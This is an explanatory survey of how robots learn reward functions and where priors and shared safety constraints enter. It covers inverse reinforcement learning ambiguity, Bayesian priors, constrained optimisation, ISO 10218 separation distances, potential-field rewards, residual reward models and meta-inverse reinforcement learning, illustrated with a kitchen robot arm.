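# Priors and shared constraints in learned reward functions for robots

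## How robots learn rewards and where a prior enters

A reward function is a rule that scores a robot's situation and its actions. Engineers train the robot, or program it to plan, to get a high total score. For a long time they wrote a separate rule by hand for each job. Since the late 1990s researchers have also tried to learn the rule from people, who can demonstrate the job, push the robot's arm when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two attempts.

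A few examples fit many different reward functions. But some of what people want hardly changes between tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not hit anyone, whatever it is carrying. An engineer can specify such requirements in advance instead of relying on each new set of examples to include them. A requirement meant to hold in every task is called a shared constraint. A prior is whatever the robot assumes about the reward before it has data on a new task. Researchers disagree about where the prior should come from and what form it should take.

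### A cup, a person and a table

A robot arm in a kitchen might carry a cup from the counter to the table while a person sits close to the straight path between them. Later, the same arm might clear plates off that table with the person still in the room. The cup task resembles an example in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), where an arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet while somebody sits nearby.

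The state at any moment is the set of facts that affect what happens next: the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup and the person. An action is a command to the joints. The dynamics determine which state follows from a given state and action, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded example of the job, such as a person guiding the arm by hand all the way from counter to table. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes demonstrations from corrections, where the person changes only part of a motion already under way, and from preferences, where the person ranks whole motions without touching the arm.

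Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature being a measured quantity such as the tilt of the cup or the distance to the nearest person:

r(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and θ lists the weights. The engineer supplies φ, and the robot has to learn θ. Suppose there are two features, time taken and closeness to the person. A straight path takes 4 units of time and accumulates 3 units of closeness, while a curved path takes 6 and accumulates 0.5. With weights of −1 on time and −2 on closeness, the straight path scores −10 and the curved path −7, so the arm takes the curved path. If the closeness weight is −0.5 instead, the scores become −5.5 and −6.25, and the arm takes the straight path, which passes closer to the person. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the path somebody chose and infers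 weights that would explain the choice.

### Why one path fits many rewards

Suppose a demonstrator guides a robot arm carrying a cup in a wide arc around a seated person. The recording fits a reward for keeping away from people and a reward for curved paths equally well. Both rewards produce the same behaviour as long as the arm repeats the same trip past the same chair. But when it starts moving plates, an arm that has learned the reward for curved paths may swing them through the space where the person is sitting.

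Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a nearly identical case in *Masked IRL*. Their robot arm carries a mug across a scene with a table, a laptop and a person, and a single demonstration could show a preference for staying close to the person, avoiding the laptop, doing both, or simply moving in curves. Corrections are ambiguous in the same way. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when somebody drags an arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture, and any of these changes could be the reason for the correction.

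Researchers have known from the start that reward learning is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this "degeneracy" and treats it as the key difficulty. Many rewards make the observed policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

More data can resolve some of this ambiguity, but part of what remains comes from what the demonstrator pays attention to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and lets its distance from a laptop vary. The laptop may not matter to them, or they may have been unable to control three things at once. In the paper's model, the probability of a path depends on the product of each feature's weight and the attention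 the person gave that feature. If the attention is near zero, so is the product, and every possible weight fits the recording equally well.

Another part of the ambiguity remains even with perfect demonstrations. Suppose the reward adds a bonus for every state the arm enters and subtracts it, suitably discounted, when the arm moves on. Over a whole trip these terms cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so they don't change the best policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states formally that behaviour identifies a reward over states and actions only up to terms of this kind, "regardless of how rich the data is". This does no harm for a robot that stays in one kitchen. But the cancellation depends on the dynamics of the robot that gave the data. On a robot that moves differently the terms may no longer cancel, so two rewards with the same best policy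 on the old arm can have different ones on the new arm. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for a standard class of problems that reward some randomness in the policy, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments resolve the ambiguity.

In practice, a household robot will not get demonstrations in many different kitchens before its first task. The usual response, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions, here called the prior, until the data single out one reward.

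### Bayes' rule for reward weights

In its strict sense a prior is a probability distribution over the possible weights, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data D:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

The prior is P(θ). The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the probability that a person with weights θ would have behaved as the demonstrator did. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

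Suppose the arm starts with probability 0.9 on "keep away from people" and 0.1 on "prefer curved paths", and the demonstrator takes the arc around the chair. If the arc has probability 0.6 under both hypotheses, then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and dividing each by their sum, 0.60, returns 0.9 and 0.1. Because the likelihoods are equal, the demonstration leaves the prior unchanged. Ten more arcs around the same chair would not change it either, and an arm that started at 0.1 and 0.9 would also stay there.

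Suppose the person leaves the room and the demonstrator carries the cup again, this time in a straight line. With nobody to avoid, "keep away from people" might give a straight line a probability of 0.8, while "prefer curved paths" gives it only 0.1. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.72 and 0.01, so the posterior probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01. If the demonstrator had instead curved through the empty kitchen, and the likelihoods were swapped, the posterior would have been 0.53 to 0.47. A single informative demonstration can nearly cancel a nine-to-one prior, and more demonstrations like it would overturn the prior.

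Ngui and colleagues built a system to collect this kind of separating evidence. It replays the arm's motion unchanged while the person moves objects in the scene until the motion becomes acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, the arm had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup beside it. When the four models learned from pushes on the arm, they all penalized the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than linking the penalty to the laptop. When they learned from edits that moved the laptop, one model came close to the true preference, two graph networks penalized too wide an area, and the older method still failed. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the result shows that such evidence can distinguish the hypotheses, but not whether ordinary users would provide it.

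The kitchen example used invented likelihoods, but real systems usually derive theirs from a model of a noisily rational person, who picks a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so that better paths are more likely and no path is impossible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put IRL into this form in 2007, with a parameter for the robot's confidence in the expert's skill. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends one such formula to every kind of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. As the assumed rationality grows without bound, the choice reduces to an inequality requiring the chosen option to score at least as high as every alternative.

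Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors, depending on what is known about the task. A uniform distribution suits someone with no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian one suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a distribution with peaks at both ends suits tasks with a few goals and many indifferent states. They also prove that when the expert behaves optimally and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns exactly the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. That algorithm has no explicit prior, but its rule for choosing among candidate rewards has the same effect as one.

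A prior can also come from earlier users. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot advises a human teammate and estimates how the person weighs health against time. In one experiment, the researchers ran the inference on data from earlier participants and used the resulting "average" distribution as the prior. In another, they used a uniform prior, as if they had no such data.

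Exact posteriors can rarely be computed, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so robots approximate them. Losey and colleagues keep only the most probable set of weights, with a Gaussian prior centred on the robot's initial guess. The width of that Gaussian also serves as the learning rate, so with a narrower prior, one push on the arm changes the weights less.

### Putting a limit on cost

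Everything so far treats distance from people as one more term in a sum, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any term in a sum. The alternative is to take safety out of the sum. A cost function c assigns cost to unwanted states or actions, for instance 1 each time the arm passes within half a metre of the person, and the robot solves a constrained problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

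J_R(π) is the average total task reward that policy π earns, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The task reward now covers only the current task, whether that involves the cup or the plates.

To solve the problem, most practical methods fold the limit back into the objective with a multiplier λ, which may not be negative. This is the Lagrangian form:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

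Since λd does not depend on the policy, the robot in effect maximises reward minus λ times cost. λ therefore sets how much task reward one unit of cost cancels out. Unlike an ordinary penalty weight, λ changes during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule, which is to add a small multiple of J_C − d to λ after each round without letting λ fall below zero. λ rises if the arm comes too close too often and falls if it stays well inside the limit.

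For one task, a well-chosen fixed penalty can do much the same job as a constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian counterpart have the same optimal value, so in principle a right penalty exists, but it is right only for that task. Suppose that passing close to the person adds 1 point of task reward when the arm carries the cup. A penalty of 2 keeps the arm away. When the arm clears the table, a close pass on each load adds 5 points, so the same penalty still leaves a net gain of 3. A limit of zero close passes forbids them in both tasks, and the update rule would push λ above 5 without anyone having to calculate it.

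Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits over penalty weights in deep learning generally. They say limits carry over between problems more naturally, because a limit sets a level in the units of the quantity that matters, while a weight sets a trade-off. Lowering a weight also looks like routine tuning, whereas a changed limit is easy to see. In some problems, no weight produces the solution that the limit would. Their example minimizes cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit smaller than 1. With a penalty on sin x instead, a weight below 1 lets sin x rise to 1, which exceeds the limit, and a weight above 1 drives it to zero.

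A penalty cannot enforce a limit if its weight, λ, cannot rise high enough. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results from capping λ in simulated driving and flying tasks. With a cap of 2, average cost was more than 8 times the limit in one task and more than 13 times the limit in another. In the second task, a cap of 5 reduced cost to about a quarter of the limit, and a cap of 10 reduced it to zero. On tasks where cost was already low, however, a high cap could reduce reward. Ramirez and colleagues would still use penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a limit met on training data may fail on new data.

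The formula above bounds the average cost over many trips, so it allows some individual trips to exceed the limit. With d = 0.1, an arm that passes too close on one trip in ten complies. Liu and colleagues use the term "hard constraint" only for a limit set at the lowest achievable cost, usually zero, so that one trip cannot offset another. A rule such as "never hit a person" requires a hard constraint.

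The problem is still ill-posed when the constraint is separate from the reward. The arc around the chair fits a robot whose reward favors the straight path but whose constraint forbids it, and it equally fits a robot that is allowed to go straight but whose reward favors the detour. Inverse constraint learning (ICL), which infers constraints from demonstrations, generally deals with this by assuming the task reward is known, then finds the constraint through a kind of game between the constraint and a policy. That assumption is reasonable for carrying a cup from one place to another, but it is a strong one for any task whose purpose is itself in doubt.

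### Where a prior can sit

In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution, but roboticists use the word for almost anything built in before the new data arrive. Where they build it in affects how easily later evidence can change it.

A distribution over weights is the most open to revision, as long as it gives no hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

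The engineer can also write a fixed term into the reward and let the robot learn a correction to it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, do this with r = r⁰ + r′, where r⁰ is the prior reward (a hand-written guess, a formula from a language model, or the output of IRL) and people's comparisons train r′. Their derivation shows how this built-in term can also be a prior in the strict, probabilistic sense. If the true reward has a Gaussian distribution centred on r⁰, the best correction fits the comparisons subject to a penalty on the square of r′. In the working system they replace the squared penalty with a cap on the size of r′, so the data can move the reward at any given state only a limited distance from r⁰.

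Choosing the features also builds in a prior, though a less obvious one. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a language model receives a description of an arm carrying a fragile coffee cup with a person beside the table, and a list of measurable features: distance to the laptop, the person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, height above the table, and tilt of the cup. The model must answer 1 for each feature that a typical human would expect to cause trouble if the robot ignored it, and 0 for the rest, including unclear cases. If a system learns weights only for the features marked 1, wrongly marking distance to the person as 0 does more damage than a bad weight would, because the reward then has no term for that distance. Mehta and Losey avoid a fixed list by training a neural network on the raw state, and add ready-made features only where they exist.

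A network's starting point is also a prior. Researchers can train a reward model on other tasks and then adjust it to a new one, but this can work badly. On a simulated button-pressing task, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues found that adjusting a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping the same reward as a fixed term and learning a correction reached 100%. The approach is still widespread. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods that use foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, to judge robot behaviour, often with one evaluator for many tasks. They tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. The best ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out the good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked how far along an attempt was more closely than whether the task's conditions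 held.

Finally, the prior can be a limit outside the reward that applies to both the cup and the plates. Data about the task then cannot override the limit, which is useful if the limit is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

Researchers hold five views on these choices. Some think engineers should write the shared behaviour in by hand, since they already know that robots must not hit people. Others would learn the shared part of the reward from many tasks, because what recurs across them is probably what people want everywhere. A third group would use many tasks to learn a separate limit that every new task must obey. A fourth would draw on language models, whose training text already contains a good deal of common sense about cups, laptops and people. A fifth cares less about where the prior comes from than about how certain it is, and wants the robot to keep it uncertain enough for the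 person in the kitchen to correct.

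## The case for writing shared behaviour in by hand

Engineers who write the shared behaviour in by hand already know many of the rules they want, such as keeping the arm far enough from a person to stop in time. Rules learned from demonstrations depend on what happened during the recording. If nobody came into the kitchen while the demonstrator carried the cup, the data contain no evidence about how the robot should act around people, but a rule written by hand would still apply.

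An inspector can also check a written rule by looking up the distance at which the arm should stop, sending a test object towards the arm and measuring what happens. A neural network trained on demonstrations does not list that distance anywhere, so the inspector can only sample its behaviour, and the samples may not be representative. Factories already rely on written rules of this kind, including a detailed one for keeping robots and people apart.

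### How far away a robot has to stay

ISO 10218 is the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots. The second edition of Part 2, which covers complete installations, came out in February 2025. One method it allows is speed and separation monitoring, where the robot may move near a person as long as it has enough distance to stop before the two meet. The formula for that distance first appeared in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the editions and found that the formula is now in a binding annex of the standard.

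Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

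At constant speeds, S_h is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction and stopping times, and S_r is the robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time. A system that does not measure the person's speed must assume 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

Suppose the kitchen arm moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then needs 0.3 s and 0.1 m to stop:

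- Person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- Robot before braking: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m
- Robot while braking: 0.10 m
- Total: 0.79 m

The allowances for intrusion and measurement error are then added. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets them at 8 cm for intrusion and 2 cm for each position error, which would bring the total for the kitchen arm to 0.91 m.

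Most of the 0.79 m comes from the person walking, so reacting and stopping quickly can matter more than moving the arm slowly. One system in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* moves at up to 5 m/s, ten times as fast as the kitchen arm. It needs 0.236 m before sensor allowances are added, because it reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100.

Robots usually slow down before they have to stop. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear and stops when somebody enters the protective field. In between, its speed falls linearly as the person approaches, so it runs at half speed when they are halfway from the warning field's outer edge to the protective field.

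Engineers can also build the rule into the controller as a hard limit, as in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). The controller predicts how small the gap would get if the arm braked to a stop, and constrains the arm's motion to keep that gap large enough. It uses this prediction rather than the current gap because the gap may keep shrinking while the arm brakes.

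The 2025 edition also includes requirements that presuppose a rule with named parameters. Hartmann and colleagues report that it sets minimum reliability levels for specific safety functions and requires protection, including checksums, against unauthorised changes to their settings. The handbook for an installation that monitors separation must state the stopping distances.

But a certified formula is only as reliable as its inputs. For a humanoid robot, the stopping time depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) could therefore only use the slowest measured stop to bound the distance, and it does not claim certification for the whole robot. The robot also has to recognise its situation correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-driving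 taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception system had misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the taxi should have stayed where it was.

The rule can also be too strict. Many factory sensors cannot distinguish a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose adding a variable for the type of object, with a shorter distance for carts, and showed that thermal cameras can pick out a person up to 4 metres away. An advantage of written rules is that an engineer can see which term to change when one is too strict.

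A more basic problem for the kitchen arm is that ISO (2025) excludes household consumer products from the standard, along with service robots that the public can approach. The standard's introduction, which appears in iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, describes workplaces with restricted access where the people allowed in are working adults. A manufacturer of home robots could borrow the formula, but following it would not make the product compliant, and a running child may well exceed 1.6 m/s. The formula also covers only the room the robot needs to stop, not how far away people would like it to stay, which may vary between people and tasks.

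### Three ways to write the rule as a reward term

A hard limit can stop the arm in time, but an arm that keeps hitting its limit will not get much done. Engineers therefore often put the rule into the reward as well, so that the policy learns to plan around people and objects.

The simplest version is a collision penalty, a fixed deduction for each step in contact with an obstacle. It is easy to write, but it scores a path one millimetre from the obstacle the same as a path one metre away. A distance-based penalty starts before contact and grows as the arm gets closer, for example in proportion to how far the arm is inside a chosen safety margin.

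An artificial potential field treats each obstacle as a hill and the goal as a valley. Oussama Khatib introduced the method in the 1980s and used it to steer robots directly, pulling them towards the goal and pushing them away from obstacles. When the field is used as a reward term, the penalty for each obstacle is the height of its hill at the arm's position. This is a distance-based penalty with a particular shape, summed over all obstacles.

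Reward designers also use the word "potential" for something with a different effect. Potential-based shaping adds a reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is the same cancellation that makes rewards ambiguous in IRL. Over a trip from s₀ to s_T, the added terms sum to

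γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero where the trip ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every path from that starting point.

For example, let Φ be −1 within half a metre of the person and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. An arm that spends three steps inside this zone loses 1 point on entering and gets it back on leaving, for a total of zero. With an ordinary penalty of 1 for each step in the zone, the same path would lose 3 points. Shaping can help the arm find a good path sooner by giving it earlier feedback, but it cannot make the arm prefer a path further from the person unless the original reward already favoured one.

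Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, wanted to create such a preference. Hao therefore made the potential-field term a plain penalty on the arm's position, which changes the best policy.

### A reaching robot with a potential field in its reward

Hao trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move its hand to a target past two pillars. Every straight line from the start to a target hits at least one pillar. The policy receives the hand's position and velocity and the target's location, but no information about the pillars. It can still learn roughly where they are, because they begin each episode in the same two places and drift by at most 15 mm. It has no way to find out how thick they are. Hao trained the policies with pillars of 3 cm radius and tested them with radii of up to 5.5 cm.

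The basic reward favours getting close to the target and arriving there, with small costs for time and for abrupt changes in speed. Each step inside a pillar costs 0.2. The simulated hand can pass through a pillar, so a collision does not end the attempt. The potential field adds, for each pillar within 8 cm,

−1.5 × ((0.08 − d) / 0.08)²

where d is the horizontal distance in metres from the hand to the pillar's surface, with zero for any point inside. At 4 cm from the pillar the term costs 0.375 per step, and at the surface it costs 1.5.

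Policies with this term kept an average minimum distance of 47.9 mm from the pillars, compared with 9.6 mm for policies without it. The table shows averages over 30 training runs for each version. Safe success means reaching the target without touching a pillar.

| Pillar radius | Safe success with field | Collisions with field | Safe success without field | Collisions without field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
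| 3 cm (training) | 94.3% | 0% | 92.5% | 6.5% |
| 3.5 cm | 94.3% | 0% | 69.3% | 30.1% |
| 4 cm | 94.3% | 0% | 32.9% | 66.7% |
| 5.5 cm | 89.4% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 90.4% |

At the training size, the two versions have similar safe success rates, and the difference is not statistically significant. The collision penalty does not reward leaving a gap, and the time penalty favours the shortest path, so the policy without the field learns to pass very close to the pillar's surface. When the pillar grows by a centimetre, neither policy adapts, and the path learned without the field now runs through the pillar. The policy with the field still passes about 78 mm from the pillar's centre, and its wider gap leaves room for most of the growth.

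The main comparison changes the size of the collision penalty as well as its shape, because inside a pillar the field adds 1.5 per step to the ordinary 0.2. To check the effect of size, Hao raised the ordinary penalty to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each value. At 5, the gap stayed at about 10 mm. At 10, it rose to 17.3 mm, but safe success on the thickest pillars was only 18%. Only two of those ten runs reached 50%, while all 30 runs with the field did. A still larger penalty might work better, but these results suggest that the arm learns to leave a gap mainly because the field's penalty starts before contact.

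Even when policies received the pillars' positions and sizes, they collided in 83.1% of attempts at the largest radius without the field, compared with at most 1.2% with it. Hao suggests that the collision penalty of 0.2 was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The extra distance made paths about 19% longer, and the arm failed to reach 5.7% of targets at the training size, mostly those at the far edge of the target area. The results were also sensitive to the field's weight. Halving it to 0.75 cut the gap to 25 mm and raised collisions on the thickest pillars to 42.8%. Doubling it to 3 nearly eliminated collisions, but three of the ten runs never learned to reach the target. An engineer who knows that the arm should keep clear of obstacles may still not know what weight to give the term.

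Hao also ran the potential field as Khatib originally did, as a planner that reads the pillars' positions and sizes at every step. It never collided and kept a gap of about 49 mm however thick the pillars were, but its paths were more than twice as long as the learned policy's. So when the robot can see the obstacle, a written rule applied at run time adapts in a way that the trained policy did not. The reward term is most useful when the robot cannot see everything it has to avoid. Even then, the evidence covers one simulated task with a fixed layout, and the collision check covered only the hand, not the rest of the arm. A person moving around a kitchen is a harder case, because a policy that cannot see the person has no fixed position to learn.

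### When designers leave something out

The main objection to hand-written rewards is that designers forget things. An engineer who remembers to keep the arm away from people may not think to stop it carrying a full cup over a laptop. Other wishes are hard to turn into a formula. Most people can tell when a robot is moving inconsiderately, but few could define inconsiderate movement in terms of joint angles.

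The hand-written part of a reward, called the prior, need not be complete. In the residual reward models of Cao and colleagues, a correction learned from people's comparisons of short clips can supply what the engineer left out. The network that computes the correction receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn where the prior is right and where it misleads. Their example is a car that has to drive around obstacles to a goal. The prior gives −1 near an obstacle and 10 near the goal. The correction would have to supply how fast the car should go and which detour loses the least speed.

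Their experiments on walking robots are an example of this division of labour. The written prior contains only a penalty for letting the torso tip over, and the same penalty is used for both a two-legged and a four-legged robot. It is enough to keep the robot standing, but the robot has to learn to walk forward from the comparisons. Staying upright is a small example of a shared constraint, although here it is only a penalty.

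The main tests covered eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In four of them, an arm did jobs such as pressing a button or opening a door. Another two repeated arm tasks with camera images as input, and the rest were the two walking tasks. A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons. The baseline was PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward from comparisons without a written prior. The versions with a prior generally learned faster than PEBBLE or reached higher scores, whether the prior came from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations.

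The advantage was larger when feedback was scarce or wrong. When the researchers cut the number of comparisons to a tenth, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with hand-written and language-model priors stayed at 85% or more. In a button-pressing test where 10% of the comparisons were wrong, a baseline without a prior succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a hand-written prior raised this to 98.8%, while one learned from demonstrations raised it to only 46.5%. With 15% wrong, the hand-written version dropped to 46%, so a good prior can make up for only a limited amount of bad feedback. The prior learned from demonstrations did better than the hand-written one in the camera-based tasks, where the engineer's formula could not use the object's current position.

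Cao and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a physical arm. For both pushing a block and picking one up and carrying it to a target, the written prior was only the distance from the hand to the block and did not include where the block should go. After 600,000 training steps, the arm succeeded at picking and carrying 85% of the time with the prior and never without it. It succeeded at pushing 70% of the time with the prior and 50% without it. After another 200,000 steps, the pushing rates were 95% and 90%.

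A poor prior did little lasting harm to performance. On two of the simulated arm tasks, training on the prior alone never got beyond 60% success, but adding the learned correction raised success to 100%, even with incomplete priors. With a prior of zero everywhere, learning was slower at first than with PEBBLE, partly because the researchers had removed PEBBLE's initial exploration phase. When they reversed the sign of the prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the goal, the robot still reached 100% because the correction learned that low prior values went with the behaviour people preferred.

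Letting comparisons overturn a prior is useful for a task reward but less desirable for a safety rule, because mistaken comparisons could overturn a correct rule. The correction in these experiments lies between −1 and 1, and in the car example the penalty for being near an obstacle is −1, so mistaken comparisons could cancel almost all of it. The researchers also scale down priors with a very wide spread so that the correction can still offset them. An engineer who wants to keep a safety rule would instead have to make the penalty too large for the correction to cancel, or remove the rule from the reward and enforce it as a hard limit.

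None of these experiments tested whether comparisons can recover a safety rule that the designer forgot. People can judge only what the clips show, so if the arm never carries a cup over a laptop during training, or nobody walks past it, no comparison will reveal that a rule is missing. Learning can therefore fill gaps that show up in everyday behaviour, such as moving too slowly or taking an awkward route, more easily than gaps that matter only in a rare accident. Another reply to the objection is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant, so the robot stays uncertain in situations the designer never considered.

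## The case for learning the shared part of the reward from many tasks

Recordings of many jobs can supply rules that an engineer forgot to write. Suppose people demonstrate carrying cups, clearing plates and wiping the table, and in all three jobs they slow the arm near a glass. The jobs have different goals, so the slowing probably reflects something people want in general. A robot that learns this could slow down near glasses in a new job, such as putting away cutlery, even if nobody has demonstrated that job with a glass on the table.

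*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, 2017) gives an early version of the idea. The reward has one part that belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks, and another that changes with the task. The robot proposes a policy for each task in turn. It sees the person's own policy only when its proposal isn't good enough, and it tries to keep the number of such failures low.

### Conduct that is a matter of degree

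Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* that the shared part should be a reward, not a limit. They want a household robot to handle delicate objects with care, save electricity and close cupboard doors, as well as move safely. Much of this is a matter of degree. Most people would like the robot to waste less energy, but nobody wants to forbid it from using energy. A hard limit amounts to a reward of minus infinity in forbidden states and zero everywhere else, so it cannot express a mild preference. An engineer could instead cap the total energy for each job, but a long job would need a higher cap than a short one.

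Glazer and colleagues also think the task reward is the easy part of the reward to write. A camera can check whether the rubbish is in the bin, whereas a rule for good conduct has to cover whatever the robot meets on the way. They therefore write the task reward by hand and learn the reward for conduct. Cao and colleagues did the reverse in their walking experiments, writing a penalty for tipping over by hand and learning the task reward from comparisons.

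### A starting point learned from many tasks

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from humans as examples of behaviour that a home robot's designers always want. Their reward is a neural network that reads images. Normally such a network starts with random parameters and needs many demonstrations. Xu and colleagues use other tasks to find starting parameters, θ, from which a few demonstrations are enough. This is meta-inverse reinforcement learning, or meta-IRL, and the training works as follows:

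1. Pick a training task and divide its demonstrations into two sets.
2. Starting from θ, take a small step that makes the first set more probable. This gives parameters for that task, φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ).
3. Check how well the adjusted reward φ explains the second set, which it has not seen.
4. Change θ so that this check goes better, on average, across all the training tasks.

L₁ is the negative log-probability of the first set under the noisily rational model, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L₁ compares how often the demonstrator visited each state with how often a robot following the current reward would visit it. States that the demonstrator visited more often gain reward. Writing L₂ for the same loss on the second set, the whole procedure solves

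minimise over θ: Σ L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ))

where the sum runs over tasks. On a new task, the robot starts from θ and takes up to about 20 such steps on the demonstrations it has.

Suppose the reward has only two weights, one on closeness to a person and one on closeness to the table. In every training task, the person weight should be −2. The table weight should be +4 when the arm should approach the table and −4 when it should move away from it. A good starting point is −2 for the person and about 0 for the table. One demonstration of a new task can move the table weight quickly. If nobody was in the room during that demonstration, the gradient for the person weight is zero, so that weight stays at −2.

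A neural network has no separate weight for people, so an update that teaches it a new destination could also change how it scores a path past someone's chair. Step 4 discourages such side effects, but only in situations that appear in the training demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues call θ a prior because of an earlier result about linear models. If the log-likelihood is quadratic, a few gradient steps from θ lead to the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The width of that Gaussian depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss, and taking fewer steps has the same effect as a narrower prior. Xu and colleagues describe this as a coarse approximation for deep networks. The robot also gets a single reward with no measure of its uncertainty, so θ is a prior mainly in the looser sense of a starting point.

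The first experiment used small maps seen from above. Each task had three objects, one of them the goal and the other two obstacles with a large penalty, and the agent preferred dirt to grass. It received demonstrations on one map and then acted on another, where the same objects stood in different places. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the learned starting point did much better than a random one, which needed 20 or more to catch up. The advantage remained when the objects were ones the network had never seen, so the network had not just memorised which pictures were obstacles. But the score was the total reward lost, which combines collisions with detours over grass, so it does not separately measure how well the agent avoided obstacles on the new map.

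The second experiment used simulated houses, which the agent saw from its own viewpoint. Training covered 1,004 tasks. On 173 tasks in new houses, with five demonstrations each, the agent fetched and delivered an object 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% when the reward network started from random parameters. When the agent only had to go to a place, the rates were 91.0% and 89.9%. Xu and colleagues also tried ordinary pre-training, which finds one reward that fits all the training tasks on average and then adjusts it. With that method, the agent fetched and delivered an object only 38.3% of the time, which was worse than starting from random parameters. Neither experiment tested keeping a distance from people.

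Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, replaced the gradient steps with a second network that turns one demonstration into a short code, called the context variable. The reward network takes this code as an input, so its parameters hold what the tasks have in common and the code holds what distinguishes the new one. An extra training term keeps the reward dependent on the code. In a simulated maze, the researchers moved a barrier to the other side after the demonstration. Policies that imitated the demonstrator scored about −29, while a new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0. An expert scored −5.4.

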